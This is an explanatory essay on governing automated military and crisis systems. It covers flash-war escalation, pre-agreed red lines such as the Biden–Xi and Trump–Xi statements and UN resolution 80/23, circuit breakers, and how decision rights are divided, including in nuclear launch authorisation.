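# Red lines, circuit breakers and human decision rights in the governance of automated military and crisis systems

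## The tools and the crisis problem they address

Armed forces use automated systems to warn of attacks, find and rank targets, advise commanders, shoot down incoming missiles and block intruders in computer networks. They buy these systems largely because they work faster than the people responsible for them. In a crisis between armed rivals, that speed makes the systems harder to control, because a machine may act, or lead a commander to act, before anyone has checked whether it is right. Governments, officers and researchers have proposed tools to reduce this danger. States could agree on limits before a crisis, build in automatic pauses and shutdown procedures, settle who may make which decisions, keep communication lines open to their rivals, and let outsiders review what went wrong.

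The tools aim to prevent unwanted escalation. Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict, whether intended or not. It can lead two states from peace to war or make an existing war more violent. The most serious escalation is from conventional to nuclear weapons.

### Four kinds of system

Early-warning systems watch for an attack, using satellites and radars to detect possible launches and software to help classify them. In a nuclear-armed state, they are part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the sensors, networks, people and procedures through which a government warns, orders and restrains its nuclear forces. Parts of NC3 have run automatically since the 1960s. Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) points out that machine learning, in which software learns patterns from examples, has a particular weakness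 here because there is no large record of nuclear attacks. Developers would have to train the software on simulated ones.

A decision-support system gathers information, ranks options or recommends actions, while a person formally decides. The best-known American example is the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. Such a system can affect a crisis without firing a weapon. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, the retired US Air Force general John Shanahan (2025) found no evidence that any nuclear state intends to put AI directly into its nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). He worries, however, that AI could influence nuclear decisions indirectly. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems, many ordinary military networks feed into them or could, and a president weighing a nuclear decision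 may not know that software shaped the briefing.

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. An old example is the Israeli Harpy drone, which hovers over an area, searches for enemy radars and strikes them. There is no agreed international definition of lethal autonomous weapons, according to the US Congressional Research Service (2026). American debate relies on the categories in Pentagon directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the directive to be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year after that.

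Automated cyber defence detects an intrusion and responds by itself, for instance by disconnecting an infected computer from the network. The case for leaving people out is clearest here. Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, said in 2016 that the United States would delegate authority to machines only in "things that go faster than human reaction time", citing cyber and electronic warfare as examples.

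Across all four kinds, people describe the human role by its place in a loop. A human in the loop must approve each action, a human on the loop can watch and intervene, and a human out of the loop does neither. According to the Arms Control Association's review of *Army of None*, a book on autonomous weapons, the Aegis air-defence system on US warships has an "auto-special" mode that launches missiles by itself while operators keep the power to abort. In that mode, the crew is on the loop. The terms are useful but imprecise. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, point out that a single attack drone may switch between human-authorised and machine-run modes as its mission changes. A label fixed when a navy buys a system is therefore a poor guide to who controls it at a given moment.

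### From sensing to acting

Soldiers call the sequence from detection to attack the kill chain. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain* divides it into six stages, from raw sensor data to the damage assessment after a strike. Put simply, a force senses something, assesses what it is, decides what to do and acts. Maven shortens each of these steps, and *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how in some detail.

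Sensors used to collect more than anyone could watch. In 2022 an executive at the satellite company Maxar estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of the firm's images. Vision software now checks the images first and draws a yellow box around each possible target. The data needed for assessment was scattered. Drew Cukor, the marine colonel who first ran the project, recalled that people spent 97 percent of their time collecting information and 3 percent analysing it. By 2024 the version at US Central Command merged 179 data sources on one map. For the decision, an algorithm proposes aircraft or other weapons that could make the strike and ranks them by time to target, distance and fuel. The user then sends the order from the same screen. Previously, staff moved the details by hand between eight or nine systems.

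The combined effect is large. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a US Army corps with about 20 people in its targeting cell matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 Iraq war that could draw on more than 2,000. In the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets, an average of at least one every minute and a half. CSIS holds that the system need not reduce rigour or judgement, but these figures count only targets and staff. They include no error rate, and nobody can work out from them how long a person looked at each target. Critics pressed this point at a hearing in Washington that September, as Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

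Militaries have reasonable grounds for wanting speed. When several missiles approach a ship from different directions, the crew has too little time to aim at each one by hand, and navies have had automatic defences for that case since the 1980s. A drone that needs no radio link is harder to jam and avoids the delay of exchanging signals with an operator. A commander who makes decisions before the enemy does can keep the enemy reacting. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led US forces against Iran, said that AI tools cut work that took hours or days to seconds, though RTÉ also reported his assurance that humans would make every final decision on what to shoot.

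Fear of a rival is another obstacle to restraint. Work conceded that American restraint might not last against a competitor more willing to hand authority to machines. That worry had become policy by January 2026, when the US Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Department of Defense, told its commanders in an AI strategy memorandum that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The same memorandum lists testing and certification among the possible "blockers" to remove, and sets up a monthly board that can waive any requirement not in statute, which would include most of the tools for restraint.

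Faster systems can also help people act cautiously. Horowitz argues that if software recognises a launch sooner, leaders gain minutes to think. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* reports that some targeting aids pause an engagement when they detect civilians nearby. Automation can lengthen or shorten the time for judgement, depending on how commanders use the time it saves.

### How a flash war would start

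A flash war is a hypothetical rapid escalation in which automated systems react to one another before people can intervene. Altmann and Sauer, a physicist and a political scientist in Germany, give the fullest account of the idea in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017).

1. Two rivals in a severe crisis place automated forces close together, such as swarms of armed drones. Each side programs its force to respond to signs of attack within a split second.
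2. One force registers a false sign. Sunlight glints off metal and the software classifies it as a rocket flame, or a drone malfunctions and swerves.
3. That force evades or fires at once, because its programmers assumed that waiting could mean losing it.
4. The other force now registers a real hostile act and answers it.
5. Each answer triggers the next, and the exchange grows or spreads.
6. Commanders on both sides learn what has happened when the fighting has already begun, and each sees an attack by the other.

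Something similar has happened between civilian programs. In April 2011, the pricing software of two Amazon sellers, each reacting to the other, drove an out-of-print biology textbook to $23.7 million before one seller stepped in. Trading algorithms helped cause the stock market crash of May 2010, which automatic trading pauses cut short. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, told 80,000 Hours that war, by contrast, has no good way to call a timeout. According to Altmann and Sauer, this is because states have no authority above them to enforce common rules, as traders on an exchange do.

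The argument needs four premises, and they are not equally strong. The speed premise is well supported at close quarters and in computer networks, but less so at long range, where ships take hours to cross a sea and even a ballistic missile flies for 10 to 30 minutes, which leaves time for a phone call. The interaction premise is that two systems together behave in ways that neither owner foresaw. It is hard to dispute that rivals cannot test their secret software against each other in peacetime. But unforeseen behaviour need not be violent, since two swarms might just as well confuse each other into doing nothing.

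Opacity means that operators cannot see why a system classified something as it did, so they cannot catch an error in the moment. Simmons-Edler and colleagues imagine a border patrol system that mistakes warning shots for an attack and returns fire, or advises soldiers to. The remaining premise is that moving first brings an advantage. Programmers will set a swarm to shoot early if hesitating would get it destroyed, but they have much less reason to if their forces can absorb an attack and still respond. Altmann and Sauer themselves exempt conflicts in which only one side has such weapons.

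Nobody has observed a flash war. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) draws lessons from a wargame at the research organisation RAND in which the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. A wargame can show that people find such a sequence believable and can stumble into it, but not how likely it is. Another finding, reported in a summary that DefenceTalk reprinted, may matter more. Players signalled resolve by changing how much autonomy their systems had, so loosening human control was itself a move in the crisis.

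A flash war may not require autonomous weapons. Price, Walker and Wiley (2018), three American officers, wrote a fictional history of a US–Chinese flash war that ends in a limited nuclear exchange, though neither side has deployed fully autonomous weapons. People on both sides who approve a machine's advice within seconds can create the same feedback loop as such weapons.

Horowitz doubts that armed forces would build such a trap, because they want weapons that work, they test them, and their leaders dislike limiting their own options. He expects the dangerous choices to come from states that lack confidence in their second strike, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. This is a fair objection to the idea that flash war is inevitable, but it is weaker as reassurance because it relies on caution and testing, which competition puts under pressure.

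### An encounter at sea

Existing rules of the road at sea and in the air are poorly suited to uncrewed craft, according to a Breaking Defense (2024) report on a wargame about collisions between American and Chinese drones. A hypothetical case shows how the proposed tools would work together.

Two states, Norvia and Estmar, both claim a strait. A year ago they agreed that no armed uncrewed vessel may come within two nautical miles of a crewed warship. This is a red line, a limit stated before a crisis that a system or state must not cross, or that triggers a stated response if crossed. One night an armed, uncrewed Norvian patrol boat swerves around a trawler and heads for an Estmari frigate. The boat's monitoring software measures the distance at 1.9 nautical miles. The reading trips a circuit breaker, a rule that automatically pauses or slows a system when a measurement passes a preset threshold,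 until an authorised person restarts it. The boat locks its weapons, idles its engines and sends an alarm.

Norvia's standing orders give the duty commander at fleet headquarters the human decision right over the boat, meaning the assigned authority to authorise, veto, stop or delegate a particular action. She could restart the patrol, but she orders the boat home. Then she calls her counterpart in Estmar on a line the two navies test every week and explains that the boat strayed and cannot fire. The frigate's captain takes his ship's defences off automatic. A month later, reviewers who neither built nor command the boat examine its logs and find that the programmers had left the two-mile limit out of the collision-avoidance software.

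Everything in this story goes well, which is a reason to distrust it. If someone had jammed the radio, no alarm would have reached the duty commander, and the outcome would have depended on the boat's default action, meaning what a system does when no human answers in time (hold, continue, return or fire). If the frigate's defences had opened fire at 1.9 miles, the pause would have come too late. And an Estmari captain who did plan an attack would benefit from knowing exactly how to make a Norvian boat lock its weapons.

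### Two ways to be wrong

A safeguard can err by acting when it should not, or by failing to act when it should. Nuclear planners call this the always/never dilemma. Their weapons must always work on an authorised order and never work without one, whether through an accident or a rogue officer. Scharre explains that these demands conflict, because a lock that stops an unauthorised launch can also obstruct a genuine order. An adversary who learns that genuine orders may fail has less to fear. Scharre thinks that AI, used well, could make nuclear forces both safer and more reliable, but that it can also be used badly.

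The same conflict affects where to set a circuit breaker. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, *M* the harm from not pausing when it is, and *N* the harm from pausing when it is not. Pausing is the better choice when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *N*, that is, when *p* exceeds *N* / (*N* + *M*). For the patrol boat in peacetime, a needless pause wastes some fuel and causes embarrassment, while a missed one could start a war. If *M* is 99 times *N*, the boat should pause when the chance of danger exceeds 1 percent. For the frigate's missile defence during an attack, a needless pause could sink the ship. If the two harms are equal, the defence should keep firing until a dangerous mistake is more likely than not. Nobody has reliable figures for these quantities in a crisis, and they can change within minutes, so a threshold that suits peacetime may be wrong an hour after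 fighting starts.

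## Red lines agreed in advance

Agreeing on red lines in advance lets rivals bargain at a calmer time. If they first discuss limits during a crisis, each will suspect the other of playing for time. The idea is much older than military AI. Most of the theory comes from Thomas Schelling, an American economist who studied how enemies restrain each other without trust, mainly in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and *Arms and Influence* (1966).

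### Why a line restrains anyone

Schelling concluded that two sides at war who can hardly talk come to respect the same limit when it is so conspicuous that each expects the other to notice it. The armies fighting in Europe in the Second World War held stocks of poison gas but did not use them in battle. Both sides could recognise "no gas" as a rule without meeting, whereas "some gas" would have raised the questions of how much, where and against whom, with no obvious answers. Rivers, borders and the distinction between nuclear and conventional explosives make good limits for the same reason. A ceiling of 40 percent does not, because 45 or 50 percent would serve about as well.

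His other idea was commitment. A threat is hard to believe when carrying it out would hurt the state that made it. The state can make it more believable by giving up some of its freedom to back down. The American garrison in West Berlin could not have stopped the Soviet army, but its destruction would have left a US president little choice about entering the war. Software that fires automatically when an enemy crosses a threshold is the extreme case, because nobody can back down.

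Dan Altman, an American political scientist, studied how states act when they are close to crossing such lines. In *By Fait Accompli, Not Coercion* (2017), he counted 112 seizures of territory between 1918 and 2016, against 13 cases in which an open threat made a state hand territory over. The typical seizure is small enough that the victim would rather accept the loss than fight a war to reverse it. In *Advancing without Attacking* (2018), he examined the Berlin blockade of 1948–49, when Soviet forces closed the roads and railways into West Berlin without firing on anyone. The Western powers responded by flying in supplies, which the Soviets could have stopped only by shooting down aircraft. Each side went as far as it could without using force and left the other to decide whether to use it first. These cases suggest that a red line rarely ends a contest and instead shifts it to actions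 the line does not cover.

### A limit on oneself and a warning to others

A "red line" can be a state's promise to limit its own systems, such as a pledge that no software will ever decide to launch a nuclear weapon, or a promise to respond if someone else crosses a threshold, such as a warning that an attack on a nuclear command network will bring retaliation. Specialists in the same US–China dialogue can also mean different things by the term. Xiao, in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, uses "red lines" for areas that both countries recognise as closed to cooperation.

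A promise to limit one's own systems is meant to reassure a rival. It fails if the rival does not believe it or if the government that made it quietly stops keeping it. A threshold is meant to deter an opponent, and it fails if the threat turns out to be a bluff or if the opponent does what Altman describes and stops just short. One state's limit can also become the other's threshold. Norvia promised to keep its armed boats two miles from Estmari warships, and an Estmari captain could reasonably have read a boat at 1.9 miles as the start of an attack.

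### What a usable line needs

The act that a red line prohibits has to be visible to the other side. Two navies can both measure the distance between two ships, but nobody outside a command post can see whether a general or a program chose a target, and a missile looks the same on radar in either case. This is the basic difficulty with almost every red line proposed for military AI.

The wording must also leave little room for argument about whether someone has crossed the line. President Obama's warning to Syria in August 2012 is the usual cautionary example. He said his red line was "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized". When reports of small gas attacks came in the following spring, officials had to argue about whether the attacks were large enough to cross it.

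Obama's warning was weak on the consequence too. He said that crossing the line would change his calculus, which told the Syrian government very little about what would follow. After a far larger attack near Damascus in August 2013, he prepared strikes, did not carry them out, and accepted a Russian-brokered deal under which Syria gave up its declared stockpile. The consequence can be milder when a state limits its own systems, but without any consequence the line is only a statement of intent. The state that broke it might have to explain itself and withdraw, or the other side might stop observing its part of the agreement.

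A rival has to know of a threshold and believe it, but does not have to agree to it. A limit on one's own systems needs the agreement of everyone who has to carry it out, including people well below the head of government. Norvia's leaders accepted the two-mile rule, but their programmers left it out of the collision-avoidance software.

### Conduct or integration

Most proposed nuclear red lines restrict conduct by prohibiting one act, an AI decision to launch. A red line could instead restrict capability or integration by keeping certain software out of certain systems altogether, for example by barring machine learning from the classification of missile launches.

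The line on conduct is as simple as "no gas", and governments can easily accept it because none of them says it wants a machine to start a nuclear war. But it covers very little. Shanahan distinguishes nuclear command and control, which in American doctrine is the president's exercise of authority over nuclear operations, from the much larger set of systems that carry information to the president and orders to the forces. A rule about the decision to use nuclear weapons applies to command and control but barely affects those systems.

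A state could therefore do all of the following without breaking it.

1. Software alerts officers to a possible launch, and they check the raw data.
2. Software also estimates how likely an attack is, and officers pass the estimate on.
3. Software ranks the possible responses.
4. Software selects one response in advance, and a countdown shows the leader how long remains to confirm or change it.

A person still decides at every step, but by the fourth step that person is choosing from options a machine generated, based on evidence a machine assessed. According to the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"*, "human in the loop" has historically meant two jobs in nuclear command. People had to "verify and analyze the information" from the warning systems and fix technical problems, and they had to make the launch decision. A red line on conduct protects only the second of these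 jobs.

A line on integration would also protect the checking, and inspectors could in principle look for the forbidden software in peacetime. In practice, nuclear forces already rely on automation, and their networks have no clear boundaries. States would have to specify which systems count, then let a rival inspect some of their most secret ones. They would also give up uses that might make them safer, such as earlier warning. A compromise between the two sorts of line would allow the software but require people to control what it does, which is roughly what the UN General Assembly asked for in 2025.

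### The lines that exist

Governments currently have few instruments for agreeing on red lines. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor, and that year's review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without an agreed document. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) nevertheless argues that the overlap of AI and nuclear weapons may offer more room for agreement than other AI or nuclear questions. So far, governments have drawn red lines in political statements and resolutions, which they can make without a treaty and abandon just as easily.

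President Biden and President Xi drew the best-known red line in Lima on 16 November 2024, when they affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments included it in their accounts of the meeting. It covers only the two countries' decisions to use nuclear weapons, not conventional strikes or cyberattacks. *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability*, from the Singapore research school RSIS, stresses that it does not deal with the integration of AI into nuclear command, control and communications. In May 2026 CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, was still urging President Trump to reaffirm it and to begin working-level talks between experts. When Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, China raised AI as a general area for cooperation, but the two did not discuss it in depth and no talks followed.

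On 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23 (short title: *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, 2025) by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The Assembly demanded "human control and oversight" over the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons, including those that use AI. It urged nuclear-weapon states to publish doctrines confirming this and stating that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". It also asked those states to report voluntarily to relevant forums on how they put the policy into practice. Resolutions of this kind do not legally bind member states, so the demand has only moral weight.

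Nuclear-armed states did not support the resolution, and its text suggests several reasons. Its main demand covers whole systems, while Biden and Xi had spoken only of the decision to use nuclear weapons. A government that voted for the resolution would invite questions about every sensor and network that feeds a warning centre. The request to publish doctrine and explain how it works conflicts with the secrecy around nuclear command, even with the exception for national security. The Assembly also opened by calling the total elimination of nuclear weapons the only absolute guarantee against their use, and "pending the total elimination" or a close variant appears four times in two pages. A state that plans to keep its arsenal may not want to endorse that language in order to support provisions on software.

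These are inferences from the wording, but one detail in the resolution supports them. The Assembly took note of a French and British policy of keeping people in control of "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". "Informing" covers much more than the launch decision. If two nuclear powers already state such a broad policy, the principle of human control was probably not the main obstacle for them.

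### The Sisson and Jiang proposals

In September 2026, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai, both members of an unofficial US–China dialogue, suggested red lines that would go beyond nuclear launch. Brookings published their pieces together as *Advancing human control of military AI*. *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), a Reuters report on AsiaOne, describes what each proposes.

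Sisson would allow only humans to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command, control and communications systems or on its strategically important infrastructure. She argues that an autonomous system might malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under an intruder's control, and the country under attack could not easily tell whether its rival had ordered the operation. Jiang would prohibit AI from deciding independently to use nuclear weapons and from attacking nuclear command systems autonomously. He would also protect critical infrastructure, including energy, finance and healthcare. He wants the two governments to agree on what "meaningful human control" means and to set up a military hotline for AI incidents. Neither government has publicly endorsed any of these proposals.

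The proposals address a real gap, because an intrusion into a warning network could convince a government that its missiles are about to be disabled. But both would prohibit only attacks started by a machine. An officer could still order a cyberattack on nuclear command, and the victim would be no better able to tell it from a machine's mistake. By Schelling's test, a flat rule against attacking each other's nuclear command networks would be better, because it requires no judgement about what happened inside the attacker's headquarters. However, spies also enter networks to read them, and such an intrusion looks much like sabotage until something stops working. Governments may also want to keep the option of attacking these networks. A limit on autonomous attacks would be easier to agree because governments would give up less, but it would also be less valuable to them.

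### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

On 20 November 2026, the day after Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. If they did, this would be the first red line between the two countries to extend beyond nuclear weapons. Bessent used the administration's term for AI, "super intelligence" or SI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), another Reuters story, records three versions of his claim, which differ in scope.

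He first said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", which would include a drone's choice of target and a ship's choice to fire at an incoming missile. He immediately added that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and a little later he described the common position as "no major military operation" without "a human being involved". These two later versions cover only major actions or operations, and he did not define "major".

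The difference is large in practice. If each American strike on the first day of the war with Iran counts as a major action, the line requires a person to be involved in every strike. If the major operation is the whole campaign, a president satisfies the line by ordering the war, and software could in principle choose every target after that. A nuclear launch is major on any reading, but even there the new wording is looser than the old, since Biden and Xi spoke of human control over a decision and Bessent spoke of human involvement.

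Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), which the Chinese government published on the day of the meeting, reports Xi saying that the two countries should guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". His remark is about AI in general and does not mention military decisions, and Xinhua does not report that Trump accepted it. The only agreement Xinhua reports is to draw up an action plan for the wider relationship.

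Two months earlier, the governments had shown that they can issue matching statements when they want to. After the September summit in Washington, they announced an AI dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. The two announcements, printed in ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that one uses "SI" where the other uses "AI", and the next meeting was due "by" November in one and "in" November in the other. No comparable pair of texts has come to light for the Shenzhen understanding. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side had explained how it would work by 28 November. For now it is best treated as an American official's description of a conversation. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they could put it in writing.

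The table compares these lines by what a usable one needs.

| Line | Can a rival see a breach? | Is the wording clear? | Is there a stated consequence? | Who accepts it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | No, even after a launch | Mostly, because it covers a single decision | No | The United States and China, under Biden |
| Resolution 80/23, 2025 | Only whether a state has published a doctrine | "Control and oversight" is open | No | 118 states, without the nuclear-armed ones |
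| Sisson and Jiang, 2026 | The attack perhaps, but not who or what began it | Clear on nuclear command, less so on infrastructure | A hotline call to explain, in Jiang's version | Neither government so far |
| Trump–Xi understanding, 2026 | No | "Major" and "involved" are open | No | The United States, by Bessent's account |

None of the red lines in the table specifies a penalty, and none gives a rival a reliable way to detect a breach. They can still be useful, because an officer who objects to a new system can cite them, and a government that breaks a public promise suffers some political damage at home and abroad. But they depend on the conscience of the state that made them and its concern for its reputation, so they are very different from the conspicuous limits, visible to both sides, that Schelling had in mind.

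### Vague words and precise ones

Critics of such statements argue that two governments can sign the same sentence and go on doing different things. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons, for example, China described the weapons of concern by five features, including that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started and that it learns and expands its abilities in unexpected ways. Hardly any weapon that a military would want has all five, so a government can sincerely support a ban on that basis and keep building nearly everything that other states mean by an autonomous weapon. Jiang calls for a shared definition because of the same worry, that each side will use identical language to justify different levels of autonomy. He concedes in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies* that researchers still have to study actual military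 applications before they can say what meaningful human control looks like in practice. The UN talks have since moved to another phrase, "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which leaves even more to circumstances.

Defenders reply that a vague statement is often the only one available, and that it can lead to a better one. They have a point. The dialogue that produced the September proposals began in 2019, and early on its members found that they needed two parallel lists of definitions, one by each side's experts, to understand each other. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* is the American list. Such work is slow and needs a political reason to continue, which a leaders' statement can supply. The record since 2024 is less encouraging. In February 2026, Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute called the Biden–Xi principle an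 important point of convergence, but she also saw signs that both countries were integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems. The principle does not cover such integration, so neither country has broken its commitment by pursuing it.

A precise limit has the opposite problem, because it shows the other side exactly what it can do without crossing the line. If the limit is two miles, boats will patrol at 2.1. If it covers armed vessels, a navy can send unarmed ones to jam radios. Altman describes this behaviour. A possible answer is to combine a few precise limits with a general duty that covers whatever they miss. The American and Soviet navies set no fixed distance in their 1972 agreement on incidents at sea. Soviet negotiators wanted one but the Americans refused, so the two sides agreed to avoid collisions and not to simulate attacks on each other's ships, and they met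 every year to review complaints. Captains understood these duties because they shared a profession. Software probably could not apply such a general duty, because it needs a number or a rule that somebody has turned into one.

Civilian AI faces a similar difficulty. Severin Field, Raymond Douglas and David Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from leading AI companies and universities for a 2026 study on AI that automates AI research. The researchers split over whether regulators should set red lines, but almost all favoured more transparency. The split may reflect how hard it is to choose a useful line. A regulator can define one precisely, for example as a score on a programming test, but within a year the test may no longer measure anything that matters. A line at the point where AI can do most of a research team's work would stay relevant, but nobody could say exactly when a company had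 crossed it.

This trade-off is smaller for military red lines that concern physical acts, because a limit of two miles will mean the same thing after ten years of software improvements. It applies in full to lines about autonomy or involvement, and most current proposals are of this kind. This is a reason to write lines about what a machine does, such as approaching, firing or entering a network, wherever the danger can be described that way.

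### Lines written into software

The most serious objection is that when an armed force programs a red line into its machines, it removes the person who might notice that the reading is wrong or that the other side has an innocent explanation. Programming the line still seems to follow from Schelling's logic, because a threat is very believable when nobody can call it off, as with a drone that always fires at a certain distance.

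Suppose Norvia programs its patrol drones to fire a warning flare at anything that comes within three miles, and Estmar programs its own to shoot back at any craft that launches something at them from close range. Each rule is reasonable alone, and each side's lawyers would probably approve it. But if two of these drones meet in fog, they will start a fight without either side knowingly crossing a line. Jiang describes a similar case in computer networks, where one country's defensive AI responds to suspicious activity and the other country mistakes the response for an attack and retaliates. Sisson makes the broader point in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* that retaliating with AI-enabled platforms creates more chances for escalation to get out of control.

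The risk of a false trigger grows with the number of encounters. If *q* is the chance that a false reading trips the trigger in one encounter, and encounters are independent, the chance of at least one false trigger in *n* encounters is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*. In a hypothetical tense month with 5,000 encounters and an error rate of one in 10,000, that chance is about 39 percent. An error rate that seems excellent for a single drone can therefore be too high for a fleet. In a real crisis, encounters would not be independent, because the same fog or software fault would affect many drones at once.

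One reply from commitment theory is that an automatic response would keep opponents so far from the line that false alarms would be rare. This holds only if opponents know where the line is, and armed forces keep their engagement software secret because an enemy who knew the rules could work around them. A secret trigger therefore carries all the risk of an automatic response without deterring anyone. The Soviet Union came close to this arrangement in the 1980s with Perimeter, a system David Hoffman describes in *The Dead Hand* (2009). Once the leadership had switched it on, Perimeter monitored for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and for silence from the high command. If it detected both, authority to launch passed to a few officers in a bunker. Its designers considered a fully automatic version but decided to keep the officers. Moscow told no one abroad that the system existed, so it had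 no deterrent effect.

The objection is therefore strong against lines that make a machine shoot and fairly weak against lines that make it hold fire, turn away or stop. A machine that shoots by mistake gives the rival something to respond to, while one that holds back by mistake does not. States could reasonably program limits on their own systems and let a person decide how to respond when a rival crosses a line. They could also tell each other the few triggers that have to be automatic, such as those of a ship's missile defence, so that each side can check them against its own. The risk for the force that holds back is that an opponent who learns where its machines stop can exploit those limits. That risk is lowest in peacetime and rises once shooting has started, so somebody must have the authority to change the rule, and the other side must know that it has changed.

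## Human decision rights: who may authorise, veto, stop and delegate

The phrase "human control", used in both the Biden–Xi statement and the UN resolution, does not specify who may change a red line in wartime or make any other decision about a system. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that governments must turn the broad principle of human launch authority into operational safeguards. One way to begin, for both nuclear and conventional weapons, is to divide control into separate rights and ask who holds each.

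### Seven rights

- To **activate** a system is to switch it on or send it out.
- To **set targets and limits** is to decide what it may attack, where and for how long.
- To **approve** an attack is to say yes to a particular one before it happens.
- To **veto** is to forbid an attack that the system would otherwise carry out.
- To **stop** is to interrupt an attack or a mission already under way.
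- To **restart** is to let the system resume after a stop.
- To **delegate** is to hand any of these rights to another person or to the machine.

Approval and veto rights look similar, but they set opposite defaults for when the operator does not respond. If the operator is dead or out of radio contact, a weapon that needs approval does not attack, whereas a weapon that the operator can only veto does.

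The right to stop a system and the right to restart it should often be held by different people. A navy can let any watch officer stop a patrol boat, because a needless stop in peacetime does little harm. Restarting the boat brings the danger back, so Norvia reserved that decision for fleet headquarters.

Armies already divide decision rights among people. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) describes a range from centralised command, where one person or a few hold nearly all the rights, to decentralised command, where many people hold them. Most forces mix the two. An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point proposes dividing the rights between people and software according to the stakes of each action. Software could move a sensor on its own, but a person would have to authorise a strike near protected civilian infrastructure. If the system detected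 that its inputs might be unreliable, it would pass the decision to a person. This leaves the operator with four possible outcomes: act, hand over, hold or abort.

The table shows how decision rights are typically divided for three systems, based on American practice. Details differ between ships and headquarters, and governments keep some of them secret.

| Right | Ship's missile defence, in automatic mode | Targeting adviser | Nuclear warning system |
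|---|---|---|---|
| Activate | Captain | Commander of the headquarters that uses it | Nobody in a crisis, because it always runs |
| Set targets and limits | Captain, within the fleet's rules | Commander, with legal advice | Senior officers, who decide what counts as an alarm |
| Approve an attack | Nobody, shot by shot | Officer with authority over the strike | President |
| Veto | Watch officer, within seconds | The same officer | Warning officers can dismiss an alarm, but nobody can veto the president |
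| Stop | Captain or watch officer | The same officer or the pilot, until release | President, for bombers but not for missiles in flight |
| Restart | Captain | Commander | Head of the warning centre |
| Delegate | Captain, to the watch officer | Commander, to a lower headquarters | President, in advance |
| Default action | Fire | Hold | Hold |

The ship fires by default because a missile a few seconds away would hit before the crew could decide. That reasoning applies only to defence against an incoming threat, and it weakens if the suspected missile could be an airliner. A targeting adviser can hold by default because most targets will still be there in an hour. Its weak point is the officer's right to approve, since the officer chooses from a list that software compiled. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* warns that such software can lead to misidentified targets or unintended escalation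 even where a person remains formally in control.

Under the nuclear warning system, the default is also not to launch, but waiting can itself be a drastic choice, because a president who waits may lose the land-based missiles if the alarm is real.

### How nuclear authorisation works

Nuclear-armed states have had to divide decision rights more carefully than anyone else, and the American arrangements are the best documented. The president holds the authority over nuclear weapons and is not legally required to get the consent of Congress or the secretary of defense.

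1. Officers at the warning centre compare reports from satellites and radars, judge whether the attack is real and alert the president.
2. The president confers with military and civilian advisers if there is time, chooses one of the prepared options and may ignore the advice.
3. The president reads out a code from a card, which proves to the Pentagon's command centre who is speaking.
4. The command centre sends the forces a short coded order, including the codes that unlock the weapons.
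5. Crews check the order against codes in their own safes and launch.

Shanahan notes that leaders may have minutes to decide if the country means to launch before enemy missiles land, but may have days or weeks in other crises.

**Sole authority** applies at the second step. Its defenders value speed and the clear rule that an elected civilian decides. The card in the third step confirms the president's identity, not whether the decision is sane or lawful. In 1973 Harold Hering, an air force major training for missile duty, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president, and the air force discharged him. Officers have a duty to refuse an illegal order, but when a senator asked Robert Kehler, a former head of US Strategic Command, in 2017 what would happen after a refusal, he said he did not know exactly.

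The **two-person rule** applies only below the president in the chain of command. There, no one may be alone with a nuclear weapon or able to launch one alone. In an underground launch centre, two officers must each confirm the order and turn their keys together, and a second launch centre normally has to send the same command. The rule guards against a rogue or deranged officer.

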